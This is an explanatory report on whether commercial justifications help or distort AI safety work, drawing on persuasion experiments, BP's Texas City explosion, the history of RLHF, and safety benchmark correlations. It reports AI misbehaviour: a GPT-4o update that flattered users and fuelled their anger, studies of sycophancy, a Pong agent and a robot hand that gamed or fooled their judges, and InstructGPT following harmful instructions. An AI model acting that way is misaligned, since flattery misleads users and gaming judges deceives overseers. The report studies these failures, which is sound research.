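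If the finding about fit carries over to AI, advocates should argue differently at different companies. An Anthropic employee who says that a filter could prevent mass death is appealing to the company's stated purpose of benefiting humanity, and may gain little by talking about revenue instead. The same argument would probably fail at a firm that sells advertising software built on another company's model.

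A catastrophic-risk justification also depends on the factual claim that the safeguard reduces the risk. When a colleague asks for a donation to flood victims, nobody doubts that the flood happened. But a manager can agree that mass death would be terrible and still doubt that the filter makes it any less likely, and moral language doesn't resolve that doubt.

### How a business case affects costly choices

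The company in the earlier example left disaster coverage out of its filter because the coverage cost more than it saved. An experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *Encouraging Sustainability* gave people similar choices about the environment.

The researchers recruited 210 professionals from 19 countries through an online platform and randomly assigned them to three groups. About 71 percent of the participants were from the United Kingdom, and slightly more than half were managers with authority over staff, budgets or purchasing. One group watched videos and read arguments that sustainability is good for business. Another saw arguments that companies have a responsibility to society and nature. Both groups also wrote down two examples of their own organisation's responsibility to improve its environmental performance. The third group saw no arguments.

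Everyone then answered questions about their own motivation and said how inclined they were to approve various investments at an imaginary company. The investments differed in cost, benefit to the company's reputation and benefit to the environment.

The business case did not make people more motivated to act. The business-case group was no more likely than the responsibility group to approve investments that would bring in money and improve the company's reputation, where one would expect the business case to work best. When an investment would cost money and do nothing for reputation, approval fell much further in the business-case group than in the other two.

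This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing distortion. If AI managers reacted the same way, a product justification would make them no keener on a filter in general and less willing to pay for the part that only matters in a disaster. The researchers suspect that talking about profit crowds out people's other reasons for acting. If so, making the argument can push managers closer to the pure profit-seeking assumed in the earlier arithmetic.

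INSEAD Knowledge reports that the business-case group was less enthusiastic than both other groups, but the summary of the journal article, *How to Encourage Business Professionals to Adopt Sustainable Practices?*, mentions only the comparison with the responsibility group. If that were the only reliable difference, the result would be less worrying, because the talk of responsibility might have raised approval while the business case did nothing. The groups would have had just 70 people each if they were equal in size, and nobody was spending real money.

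The participants expected the opposite result. They thought the business case was the more effective way to get companies to act, just as employees in earlier research preferred economic language. Advocates of AI safeguards could easily share this intuition, but their confidence in it is not much evidence that it is right.

Appeals to financial benefit can still persuade people when the benefit is real. At a German car company, researchers emailed employees who were about to order a new car, encouraging them to choose an electric one. The emails appealed to emotion, social norms or cost savings. They increased orders of electric cars among the 170 employees in the experiment, and the message about savings had the largest and longest effect, although none of the effects lasted very long. Unlike the INSEAD participants, these people made actual purchases. But an electric car gave them both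 the saving and the environmental benefit, so the experiment doesn't show how a message about savings would affect someone's willingness to pay extra for a benefit to other people.

INSEAD Knowledge recommends making both arguments at once and being open about where they conflict. For a weapons filter, that would mean telling managers that the filter should help keep customers, but that its weapons coverage will probably never pay for itself and is worth having anyway.

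### When the business case repels people

A company's stated reasons also reach people outside it, including people it wants to hire. In *The business case for diversity backfires* (2022), Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan first used an algorithm to classify the reasons Fortune 500 companies, the largest US companies by revenue, gave for valuing diversity. About 80 percent made a business case, according to Carrier Management (2022), and fewer than 5 percent said diversity was a matter of fairness. The rest gave no reason or made no public statement.

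Georgeac and Rattan then ran five experiments in which people read a company's diversity statement and said how much they would expect to feel they belonged there. Four of the experiments are easy to compare.

| Participants | What they read | Effect of the business case |
|---|---|---|
| **151 LGBTQ+ professionals** | Business case or fairness case | They expected to belong less and found the company less attractive |
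| **371 job seekers in science and engineering** | Business case or fairness case | Women expected to belong less, but men did not |
| **509 people, in a follow-up on women in science and engineering** | Business case or fairness case | Women again expected to belong less, because they felt their identity was under threat |
| **480 African American students** | Business case, fairness case or no reason | They expected to belong less than with either alternative |

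The fifth experiment, with 1,019 people, found the same result for African Americans with a much smaller change to the text, so the effect does not seem to depend on one clumsy statement. The comparison with no reason at all also shows that a company could have done better by not giving one.

The nearest equivalent in AI would be a safety researcher deciding where to work. If a company advertises its safety team by saying that safe products win more customers, the researcher might conclude that the team will shrink as soon as safety stops being profitable, and take a job elsewhere. Losing such people could weaken every safeguard the company has, including those with no product benefit.

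But the experiments support this only loosely. London Business School's *The business case for diversity is backfiring* explains that the job seekers worried about being judged through stereotypes about their identities. Safety researchers have no comparable stereotype to fear, so if a business case puts them off, it must be for another reason, such as doubt about the company's sincerity. The experiments also tested job seekers rather than managers deciding what to buy. Georgeac told TIME that job seekers are still outside the firm and therefore alert to subtle signals about what it is like. The results are about recruitment, so a business case that repels recruits could still persuade the finance department.

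Mayer's slides also report three studies of diversity that did involve managers and their hiring strategies. The business case had no direct effect overall. It worked better with white men, while the moral case worked better with women and members of racial minorities. An advocate inside an AI company might therefore need one argument for the sales team and another for the researchers. The two groups could then agree to different safeguards without realizing it until they have to decide how strict a filter should be.

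### Why two climate studies disagree

Climate campaigners have debated this for longer. Some think the side benefits that cutting emissions can bring, such as new jobs and cleaner air, will win over people who don't worry about the climate. Two studies from 2016 seem to contradict each other on this.

Paul Bain and colleagues asked more than 6,000 people in 24 countries what society would be like if people acted on climate change (*Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*). Those who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, were more motivated to act. These beliefs were about as closely linked to motivation as the belief that climate change is important, and the pattern also held for people unconvinced that climate change is real.

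Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*. In two experiments with 1,664 Americans (1,675 according to Climate Home News), they randomly assigned people to read texts that justified climate policy by reduced climate risk, economic benefits, stronger communities or better health. They then measured support for policies, willingness to change behaviour and willingness to act as an environmentally engaged citizen. The texts made very little difference to any of these, and none of the average effects was statistically significant. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some texts appeared to reduce policy support by a fairly large amount, but this could also have been due to chance.

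Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Bain and colleagues looked at beliefs people already held, while Bernauer and McGrath looked at whether a short text could change anyone's mind. People who expect climate action to create jobs may support it more, but reading a paragraph about jobs may not lead anyone to expect them. A survey also can't rule out that people come to believe good things about climate action because they already favour it.

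The same gap could exist at an AI company. Managers who believe that a filter wins contracts are probably more willing to fund it. A slide about contracts may not convince the others, but a signed letter from a customer might. So advocates probably gain more by finding benefits that companies have missed, as Elicit's post recommends, than by rewording ones that managers already know about.

Bernauer and McGrath suggest that they got this result because people have already heard many competing claims about climate policy, and because politics, income and social surroundings shape people's views more than any one message can. The two expect framing to work better on people who know little about an issue or have weak opinions on it. Many managers may have fit that description on AI catastrophe a few years ago, but executives at a leading AI company are less likely to fit it now that their industry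 argues about the subject in public.

Later research is more favourable to side benefits, though not consistently. *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support* reports an experiment with 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States that randomly varied the tone, theme, scale and date in each message. Support rose when messages were positive, global, and about health or the environment. The experiment also tested an economic theme, which the title doesn't list among those that increased support. Outlook Business' *Linking Climate to Health Doubles Public Support, Says Report* cites a study in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa that found health messages twice as effective as others.

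In *The appeal of climate program framing depends on climate beliefs*, 853 agricultural producers compared public climate programmes. Overall, they were more supportive of programmes that emphasised side benefits, and economic benefits increased support more than social or environmental ones. But emphasising side benefits did not win over the farmers who were most sceptical about climate change.

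That last result is a problem for the product justification, which is meant to persuade managers who don't take the danger seriously. But the evidence is mixed. The Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation that Outlook Business also cites, says health messages increase support even among people who tend to be less concerned. All of these studies also asked the public for their opinions, and a manager who can earn $30 million from a filter has a much stronger reason to change course than a citizen reading about green jobs.

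Bernauer and McGrath also argue that time, money and public attention are limited, so a campaign that uses them to promote side benefits has less left for explaining the risk. Similarly, an advocate who gets half an hour a year with the board must choose how much of it to use on product benefits and how much on catastrophic risk.

### Texas City and the wrong measure of safety

Even if the business case persuades a company to take safety seriously, the company can still measure the wrong thing. BP had a commercial interest in preventing everyday injuries, which led to lost working days and compensation payments, and its record on them was improving before it had one of the worst American industrial accidents in decades.

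On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, an instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170.

BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker Panel's report, published in 2007, distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about preventing accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one or two people. Process safety is about preventing leaks, fires and explosions. The panel found that BP had judged its safety mainly by injury rates, and had wrongly taken their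 improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

Injury rates and the danger of an explosion can diverge because they have different causes. Handrails and protective gloves prevent many injuries, but keeping a tower from overflowing takes working instruments, regular inspections and enough trained staff during a restart. If a company cuts its maintenance budget and pays for a campaign against falls, its injury rate can improve while the danger of an explosion grows.

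This is hard to notice because major accidents are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year and a 1 in 500 yearly chance of an explosion. New managers halve the injuries but neglect maintenance, which triples the yearly chance of an explosion to 3 in 500. The refinery still has a 94 percent chance of going the next ten years without an explosion. The managers would almost certainly see a decade of improvement and could receive bonuses for it.

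Everyday failures are informative about the risk of a disaster when they share a cause with it. A company can learn a good deal about the risk of an explosion from small leaks and faulty alarms, but very little from sprained ankles. The Baker Panel therefore recommended that BP track process safety with its own set of indicators, including some that would reveal weaknesses before an accident happened.

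An AI company would repeat BP's mistake if it took a fall in complaints about its chatbot as evidence that its safeguards against weapons misuse were working. Most complaints concern rude or wrong answers, and people who want help with a nerve agent don't complain when they get it. A better measure would be how often skilled testers get past the filter, because they succeed or fail for the same reasons as a real attacker. This is another example of the multitask problem, except that BP's managers could have measured process safety much better than they did.

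Refineries are an imperfect comparison for AI because they had decades of explosions and leaks to learn from, while AI developers have no record of catastrophes to check their indicators against. Texas City also does not show that reducing everyday injuries caused the explosion. BP could have worked to prevent both everyday injuries and major explosions, and a company that ignored small accidents would hardly be safer.

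### Why airlines stopped advertising safety

Although passengers care about surviving a flight, airlines mostly avoid advertising their safety records (Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Fortune). The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, large bodies of water, night flying or maintenance work in their advertisements, because any of these might make people think of a crash.

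Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s with a campaign to reassure passengers that it was safe, at a time of hijackings and bomb threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. According to Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, this finally convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

Gioino thinks Anthropic is making a similar mistake. One of its television advertisements opened with a burning house, then showed facial recognition, a person sleeping on a street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Sam Altman, who runs rival OpenAI, at first took it for satire. Gioino accepts that warnings about catastrophe work on engineers, investors and business customers, who see them as a sign of diligence. But the public may conclude that all AI is dangerous, including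 Anthropic's. Amodei disagrees, and blames the public's low opinion of AI on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised.

Gioino's evidence is historical and includes no measurement of how safety advertising affects sales. Volvo's success suggests that such advertising can work for some products. Perhaps drivers feel that choosing a safe car gives them control over their safety, which airline passengers feel they lack.

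If Gioino is right, the product justification for a weapons filter is weaker than it looks. A company can't easily charge more for protection that it would rather not mention to ordinary customers. It would do better to advertise reliability or privacy, which would give its sales staff reasons to ask for those features. Business customers are an exception, and they may matter most to a company like Anthropic.

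Still, airlines kept maintaining their aircraft after they stopped advertising safety, because regulators require maintenance and a crash can ruin an airline. The law also requires the safety demonstration, so airlines have kept it even though passengers would rather not think about it, and have turned it into short films and songs. A safeguard can evidently survive without appealing to customers if companies have another reason to keep it.

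### Arguing for responsible AI inside companies

None of the experiments above took place inside an AI company, so interviews with people who argue for safety at these companies are more useful for understanding what happens there. Most of these people work on what companies call responsible AI, which covers problems such as bias and privacy more than catastrophe.

Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many described companies that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the prospect of regulation. Nobody was clearly accountable for responsible AI work, and it did not count toward the usual performance measures. An employee at such a company has good reason to present a fairness concern as a risk to the company's reputation. But this business case depends on news coverage and may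 weaken when the coverage fades.

Sanna Ali and colleagues also interviewed technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They reported that staff struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. The results of ethics work were hard to express in the numbers managers used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships staff depended on. Raising a problem could therefore put an employee's position at risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. Dutton and Ashford had predicted that issue sellers would risk their reputations. A business case may be attractive partly because it reduces that risk, since employees rarely get into trouble for trying to make the company money.

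This gives a product justification a benefit that the persuasion experiments could not measure. Even if it convinces managers no better than a warning about catastrophe, it may let a nervous employee raise the issue at all. The interviews can't show how often this happens. The interviewees also chose to take part, and some may have had unusually bad experiences.

Companies' public documents differ from the interviews. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed how the language in 75 safety-related documents from three AI chatbot companies established authority and responsibility. The companies presented risk as broad and urgent, and as something to manage through continuous monitoring, deliberate attempts to break their own models, and gradual release. They spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments, but left it unclear who would be accountable if something went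 wrong.

Gradual release, which is also on that list, lets a company learn from a model's failures while they are still small, and sell the model at the same time. When an action is both a safety measure and a product launch, it hardly needs a separate business case. De and colleagues worry that such language lets companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight. Their method relies on interpretation and can't reveal what executives intended.

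De and colleagues also cite critics who think that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and the worsening of existing inequalities. This concern is the reverse of distortion as defined here. These critics would have less reason to object if a product justification shifted a company's effort towards everyday failures, provided that the effort helped the people being harmed and not just paying customers.

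## What happened to earlier safety research that proved commercially useful?

The persuasion experiments show how managers respond to an argument, but not what happens to a safety technique once companies build products on it. Two older lines of research give some idea of that. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as alignment research and became a standard step in making chatbots. Robustness researchers study how AI systems fail on unusual or hostile inputs, and advocates of this work often cited everyday dangers, such as a self-driving car misreading a stop sign.

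### How training from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving it a numerical reward for good behaviour. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a clean table or a well-scrambled egg. If the formula is slightly wrong, the system may earn a high reward without doing what people wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) linked this problem to concerns that AI systems' objectives would not match human values.

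Their solution was to learn the reward from people's choices. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score r. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer either one is 50 percent. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Chess ratings predict winners in much the same way. The robot then practised whatever earned a high score, while people continued comparing clips of its latest behaviour to keep the reward model up to date.

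The method needed little human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a much less elegant backflip.

The method also failed in some experiments. In one, a computer program stood in for the human judges and compared clips only at the start of training. A system playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. This research also produced the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object, which Guest and colleagues use as a warning. OpenAI fixed that problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that the human judges could see depth, but only after someone had noticed the trick.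 Because the method rewards whatever looks right to the judges, it can also reward tricks that nobody has noticed, and researchers can't design fixes for those.

Both companies presented the work as safety research. OpenAI described it as a step towards safe AI, and Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) introduced it in *Learning through human feedback* as the work of DeepMind's technical safety team. But Christiano and colleagues also hoped it would help apply reinforcement learning to complex real-world tasks, so the method had a practical justification years before it was used in a product.

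### From robots to chatbots

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, which could continue almost any text but often didn't do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked different answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

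The result was InstructGPT. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85 percent of the time. Its best-known success is that people also preferred a small version to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, but the same-size comparison is easier to interpret. In tasks such as summarising, where every fact should come from the text supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. They also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful, but were not significantly less biased.

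Ouyang and colleagues made the commercial argument openly. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3. (Leike's higher estimate also counts staff and contractors.) For OpenAI's customers, alignment was a cheaper way to get a better model than making the model bigger. Ouyang and colleagues also considered the low tax good news for future, more capable systems, because companies might not adopt an alignment technique with a high tax.

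OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. Anthropic and Google also used human feedback to train Claude and Gemini. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes learning a reward from human comparisons as standard in modern alignment pipelines.

The timing suggests that commercial value sped up the adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers spent about five years applying it to games, robots and text summaries, and it spread through the industry soon after ChatGPT, which was trained with it, became popular. Nobody can know what would have happened if customers had disliked the results, but it seems unlikely that so many competing developers would have paid people to rank answers if this had made their products worse.

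However, the method that spread was a way to satisfy particular people, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged. InstructGPT learned the preferences of contractors who followed OpenAI's instructions and agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. The requests came mostly from OpenAI's customers. The researchers warned that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people might not want.

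InstructGPT also usually did what users asked, even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that models are easier to misuse when they follow instructions better. They noted that the same training could teach a model to refuse, but a company has to choose to use it that way. The version that customers liked arguably raised the risk of catastrophic misuse until models got better at refusing.

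### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

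OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. During training, the company combines several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

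The update then went through four kinds of checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated tests** | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| **Trial with a small number of users** | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| **Safety tests** | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
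| **Conversations with expert testers** | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

None of the tests that could delay a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems. When its testers' unease conflicted with the favourable numbers, the company relied on the numbers.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

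This is close to the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Approval was easy to count and honesty was not, so adding a stronger reward for approval made the model somewhat less honest. It also fits the definition of distortion fairly well, because a measure of customer satisfaction changed what counted as success in an alignment method. It is less clear whether the added reward weakened protection against catastrophe. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan doesn't threaten mass death, and OpenAI ran separate tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons on its most advanced models.

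OpenAI's account is limited evidence, because the company wrote it a few days after a public embarrassment and outsiders can't check how much weight it gave each signal. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent its admission that it overruled some of its own experts because users liked the product.

### What researchers have measured since

Restoring an older GPT-4o did not end the problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models told the user that they were not at fault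 in 51 percent of these cases.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than those who talked to a more critical version, and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The final version, published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people and a 49 percent difference between models and humans.

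Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy. That may be slightly too strong, since OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. The experiments measured people's opinions after short conversations, not whether customers cancel subscriptions. But they do suggest that a company would notice only flattery blatant enough to annoy people, and could keep profiting from milder flattery.

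Shapira and colleagues worked out when human feedback makes sycophancy worse. In their model of training, the probability of each possible answer changes according to the rule

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β·r)

where r is the reward model's score and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model agrees with it 30 percent of the time before training. If agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections and β is 1, the model will agree 54 percent of the time after training. If β is 2, this rises to 76 percent. But if corrections score one point higher and β is 1, agreement falls to 14 percent. So the same training can increase or reduce flattery, depending on which kind of answer the reward model prefers. It also matters less when the model is already confident. A model that agrees 1 percent of the time at first would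 agree less than 3 percent of the time after the first kind of training.

The researchers tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question and scored them all. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers generated several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Across all the questions, a model fully trained against a reward model was more sycophantic than the version without that training. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, cautions that human feedback does not always amplify sycophancy.

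Shapira and colleagues offer an untested idea that is especially relevant to GPT-4o. They suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. InstructGPT's contractors mostly rated answers to other people's requests, whereas ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own. If they are right, these user ratings, which are a company's best measure of customer satisfaction, are also the training signal most likely to teach a model to flatter.

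The researchers also derive a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. The penalty should be just large enough that training does not make the model more sycophantic. They have not tested this version in practice, and it requires a reliable way to detect when the model agrees with a false belief, which is difficult when the model only hints at agreement.

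### Did product value spread alignment or flattery?

People who see this history as a success can say that a safety technique reached nearly everyone who uses a chatbot because it made the chatbot better. It roughly halved how often a model invented facts, at a small cost. Commercial use also gave researchers data they could not have collected from simulated robots. Ouyang and colleagues valued this feedback because it showed them what worked, and noted that several proposals for aligning superhuman AI build on human feedback. On this view, even sycophancy looks manageable, since the reward models favoured corrections on most of Shapira and colleagues' questions and OpenAI could withdraw a bad update in a few days.

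Critics can answer that the technique teaches a model to please its judges, which matches doing what they want only if they can tell the two apart. The robot hand fooled its judges in 2017, and the flattering GPT-4o got good ratings from its trial users in 2025. People found both faults because they were visible to someone. A highly capable system might produce code with a hidden flaw, or a plan whose harmful effects appear years later, and people would reward it because it looked good. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that improving current models did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

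Both sides describe real effects, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The method clearly spread and improved behaviour that people could judge. There is good evidence that it can reward pleasing answers over true ones, but much less on whether it hides the sort of fault that could cause a catastrophe, because such a fault would be hard to find by judging behaviour. The case mostly shows what can happen after a safeguard is adopted as a product fix. The 2017 method left open whose judgement to use, and a company that answers to customers will be tempted to use theirs.

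### Adversarial examples and foggy photographs

Training from human feedback also depends on robustness. A reward model is a neural network, and the language model's training amounts to a long search for answers that the network scores too highly, which can include flattery.

Researchers first studied this weakness mainly in image recognition. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In a common attack, a computer calculates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error, changes every pixel a little in that direction, and repeats, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. In one standard test, the limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. The altered picture may look the same to a person.

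Corruption robustness is how well a model handles accidental damage to its inputs. Researchers add fog, blur or camera noise to photographs and measure how many more mistakes the model makes. This work is easy to justify by everyday uses, since a self-driving car has to work in fog.

The everyday justification for research on tiny deliberate changes to a model's input was weaker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, so they don't need a change too small for people to notice. Attackers can also often choose any input they like instead of starting from a particular picture. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to specify the attacker's goal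 and what the attacker can change.

This shows a risk of justifying long-term research by a present-day danger. Critics can refute the present-day justification, and people may then lose interest in research that had a better one. A common long-term argument is that future AI agents may be guided by networks that stand in for human values, and will put constant pressure on those networks by searching for actions that score well. The objection that an attacker could just knock over a stop sign doesn't affect that argument. But a defence against tiny changes to pixels may not help much with the long-term problem either, so the criticism was still useful to anyone choosing what to study.

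### Safety scores that rise with capability

Everyday usefulness can also affect how researchers measure progress. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether popular safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure safety or just how capable a model is.

The researchers began by collecting the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models and gave each a single capability score. Among the examples they list, scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model.

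They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100 percent, opposite rankings give −100 percent, and unrelated rankings give about zero. If two rankings of four models differed only in the order of the top two, the correlation would be 80 percent. For image models, the researchers measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph recognition test.

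| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| **Recognising difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A)** | 97.9% |
| **Questions for research on supervising superhuman AI (QuALITY, GPQA)** | 88.8%, 77.7% |
| **Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS)** | 82.2% |
| **Resistance to misleading text (ANLI)** | 81.5% |
| **Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA)** | 81.2% |
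| **Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena)** | 78.7%, 62.1% |
| **Social bias (three benchmarks)** | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| **Resistance to jailbreaks (three benchmarks)** | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| **Resistance to tiny deliberate changes in images** | −41.8% |
| **Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games (MACHIAVELLI)** | −49.9% |
| **Avoiding sycophancy** | −66.8% |
| **Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (three benchmarks)** | −87.5% to −81.1% |

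For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 percent as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Correlations with the computation used in training were mostly similar, so a company could raise many of these safety scores just by training a bigger model.

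The results for robustness depended on the kind of test. Scores on fixed collections of difficult examples closely tracked capability. These collections may have measured something separate from capability in earlier models, but stronger models could handle them by then. Robustness to jailbreaks and to attacks that search for a model's weaknesses did not track capability as closely. This matters for catastrophic misuse because a determined attacker would also search for weaknesses.

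A high human preference score doesn't show that a model is safe, because people like capable assistants and a model can raise its score by getting better at coding. Ren and colleagues report that critics call this "business alignment", meaning that a model learns to do what customers find useful.

They also describe how researchers studying corruption robustness drifted from measures that controlled for a model's general ability to less informative ones that rise with it. Suppose an old model misreads 20 percent of clear photographs and 50 percent of foggy ones, while a new model misreads 10 percent and 42 percent. The new model makes fewer mistakes in fog, but fog adds 32 percentage points to its error rate, compared with 30 for the old model, so it is no better at coping with the fog itself.

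A car maker would sensibly choose the new model, because passengers care about the total number of mistakes. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a technique for coping with fog works needs the other measure. Justifying safety work by its benefit to products therefore favours the measure that rises with capability, even if nobody intends to mislead. Ren and colleagues don't show that commercial pressure caused the drift, though. They think a popular measure will attract pressure to raise the score by whatever means is easiest. They also blame researchers who present ordinary work as safety to win grants, and a habit of treating anything from a safety team as safety research.

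Companies sometimes use a benchmark in a way its creators did not intend. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses ambiguous questions to reveal stereotypes. For comparison, it also includes questions whose answers are clear from the context. Scores on the clear questions have a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting these scores as a measure of safety.

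### What a correlation can prove

If a safety score closely follows capability, a higher score on a new model is weak evidence that the developer did anything special for safety. Companies will probably also raise such a score just by building better models, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that persist or get worse as models improve. Advocates have little need to justify safety work by its product benefits if companies will make the same improvement anyway.

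A property that correlates highly with capability can still be valuable. A model that gives the wrong dose of a medicine less often is safer for patients, whatever the reason for the improvement. The correlation also doesn't show that capability will solve the problem in time. If a model's failure rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent while its use grows from 1 million requests a day to 100 million, the number of failures rises from 100,000 a day to 1 million.

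The correlation also applies to comparisons between different models, and it can disappear when a researcher compares two versions of the same model. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. Size could not explain the difference, because the models compared had the same design. TruthfulQA can therefore be a reasonable way to test a training technique even if it is a poor way to compare companies, although Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will limit a benchmark to that use once it becomes popular.

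A low correlation with capabilities doesn't establish a benchmark's quality, as Ren and colleagues note. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero and be useless. A strongly negative correlation can be a real warning, as with sycophancy, but it can also result from how the benchmark defines safety. The weapons benchmarks give better safety scores to models that know less, so capable models do badly on them almost automatically.

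The figures come from models available in 2024, many from the same few families, and current models are much more capable. Some correlations have probably changed, as they did for the older robustness tests.

### Safety benchmarks in 2026

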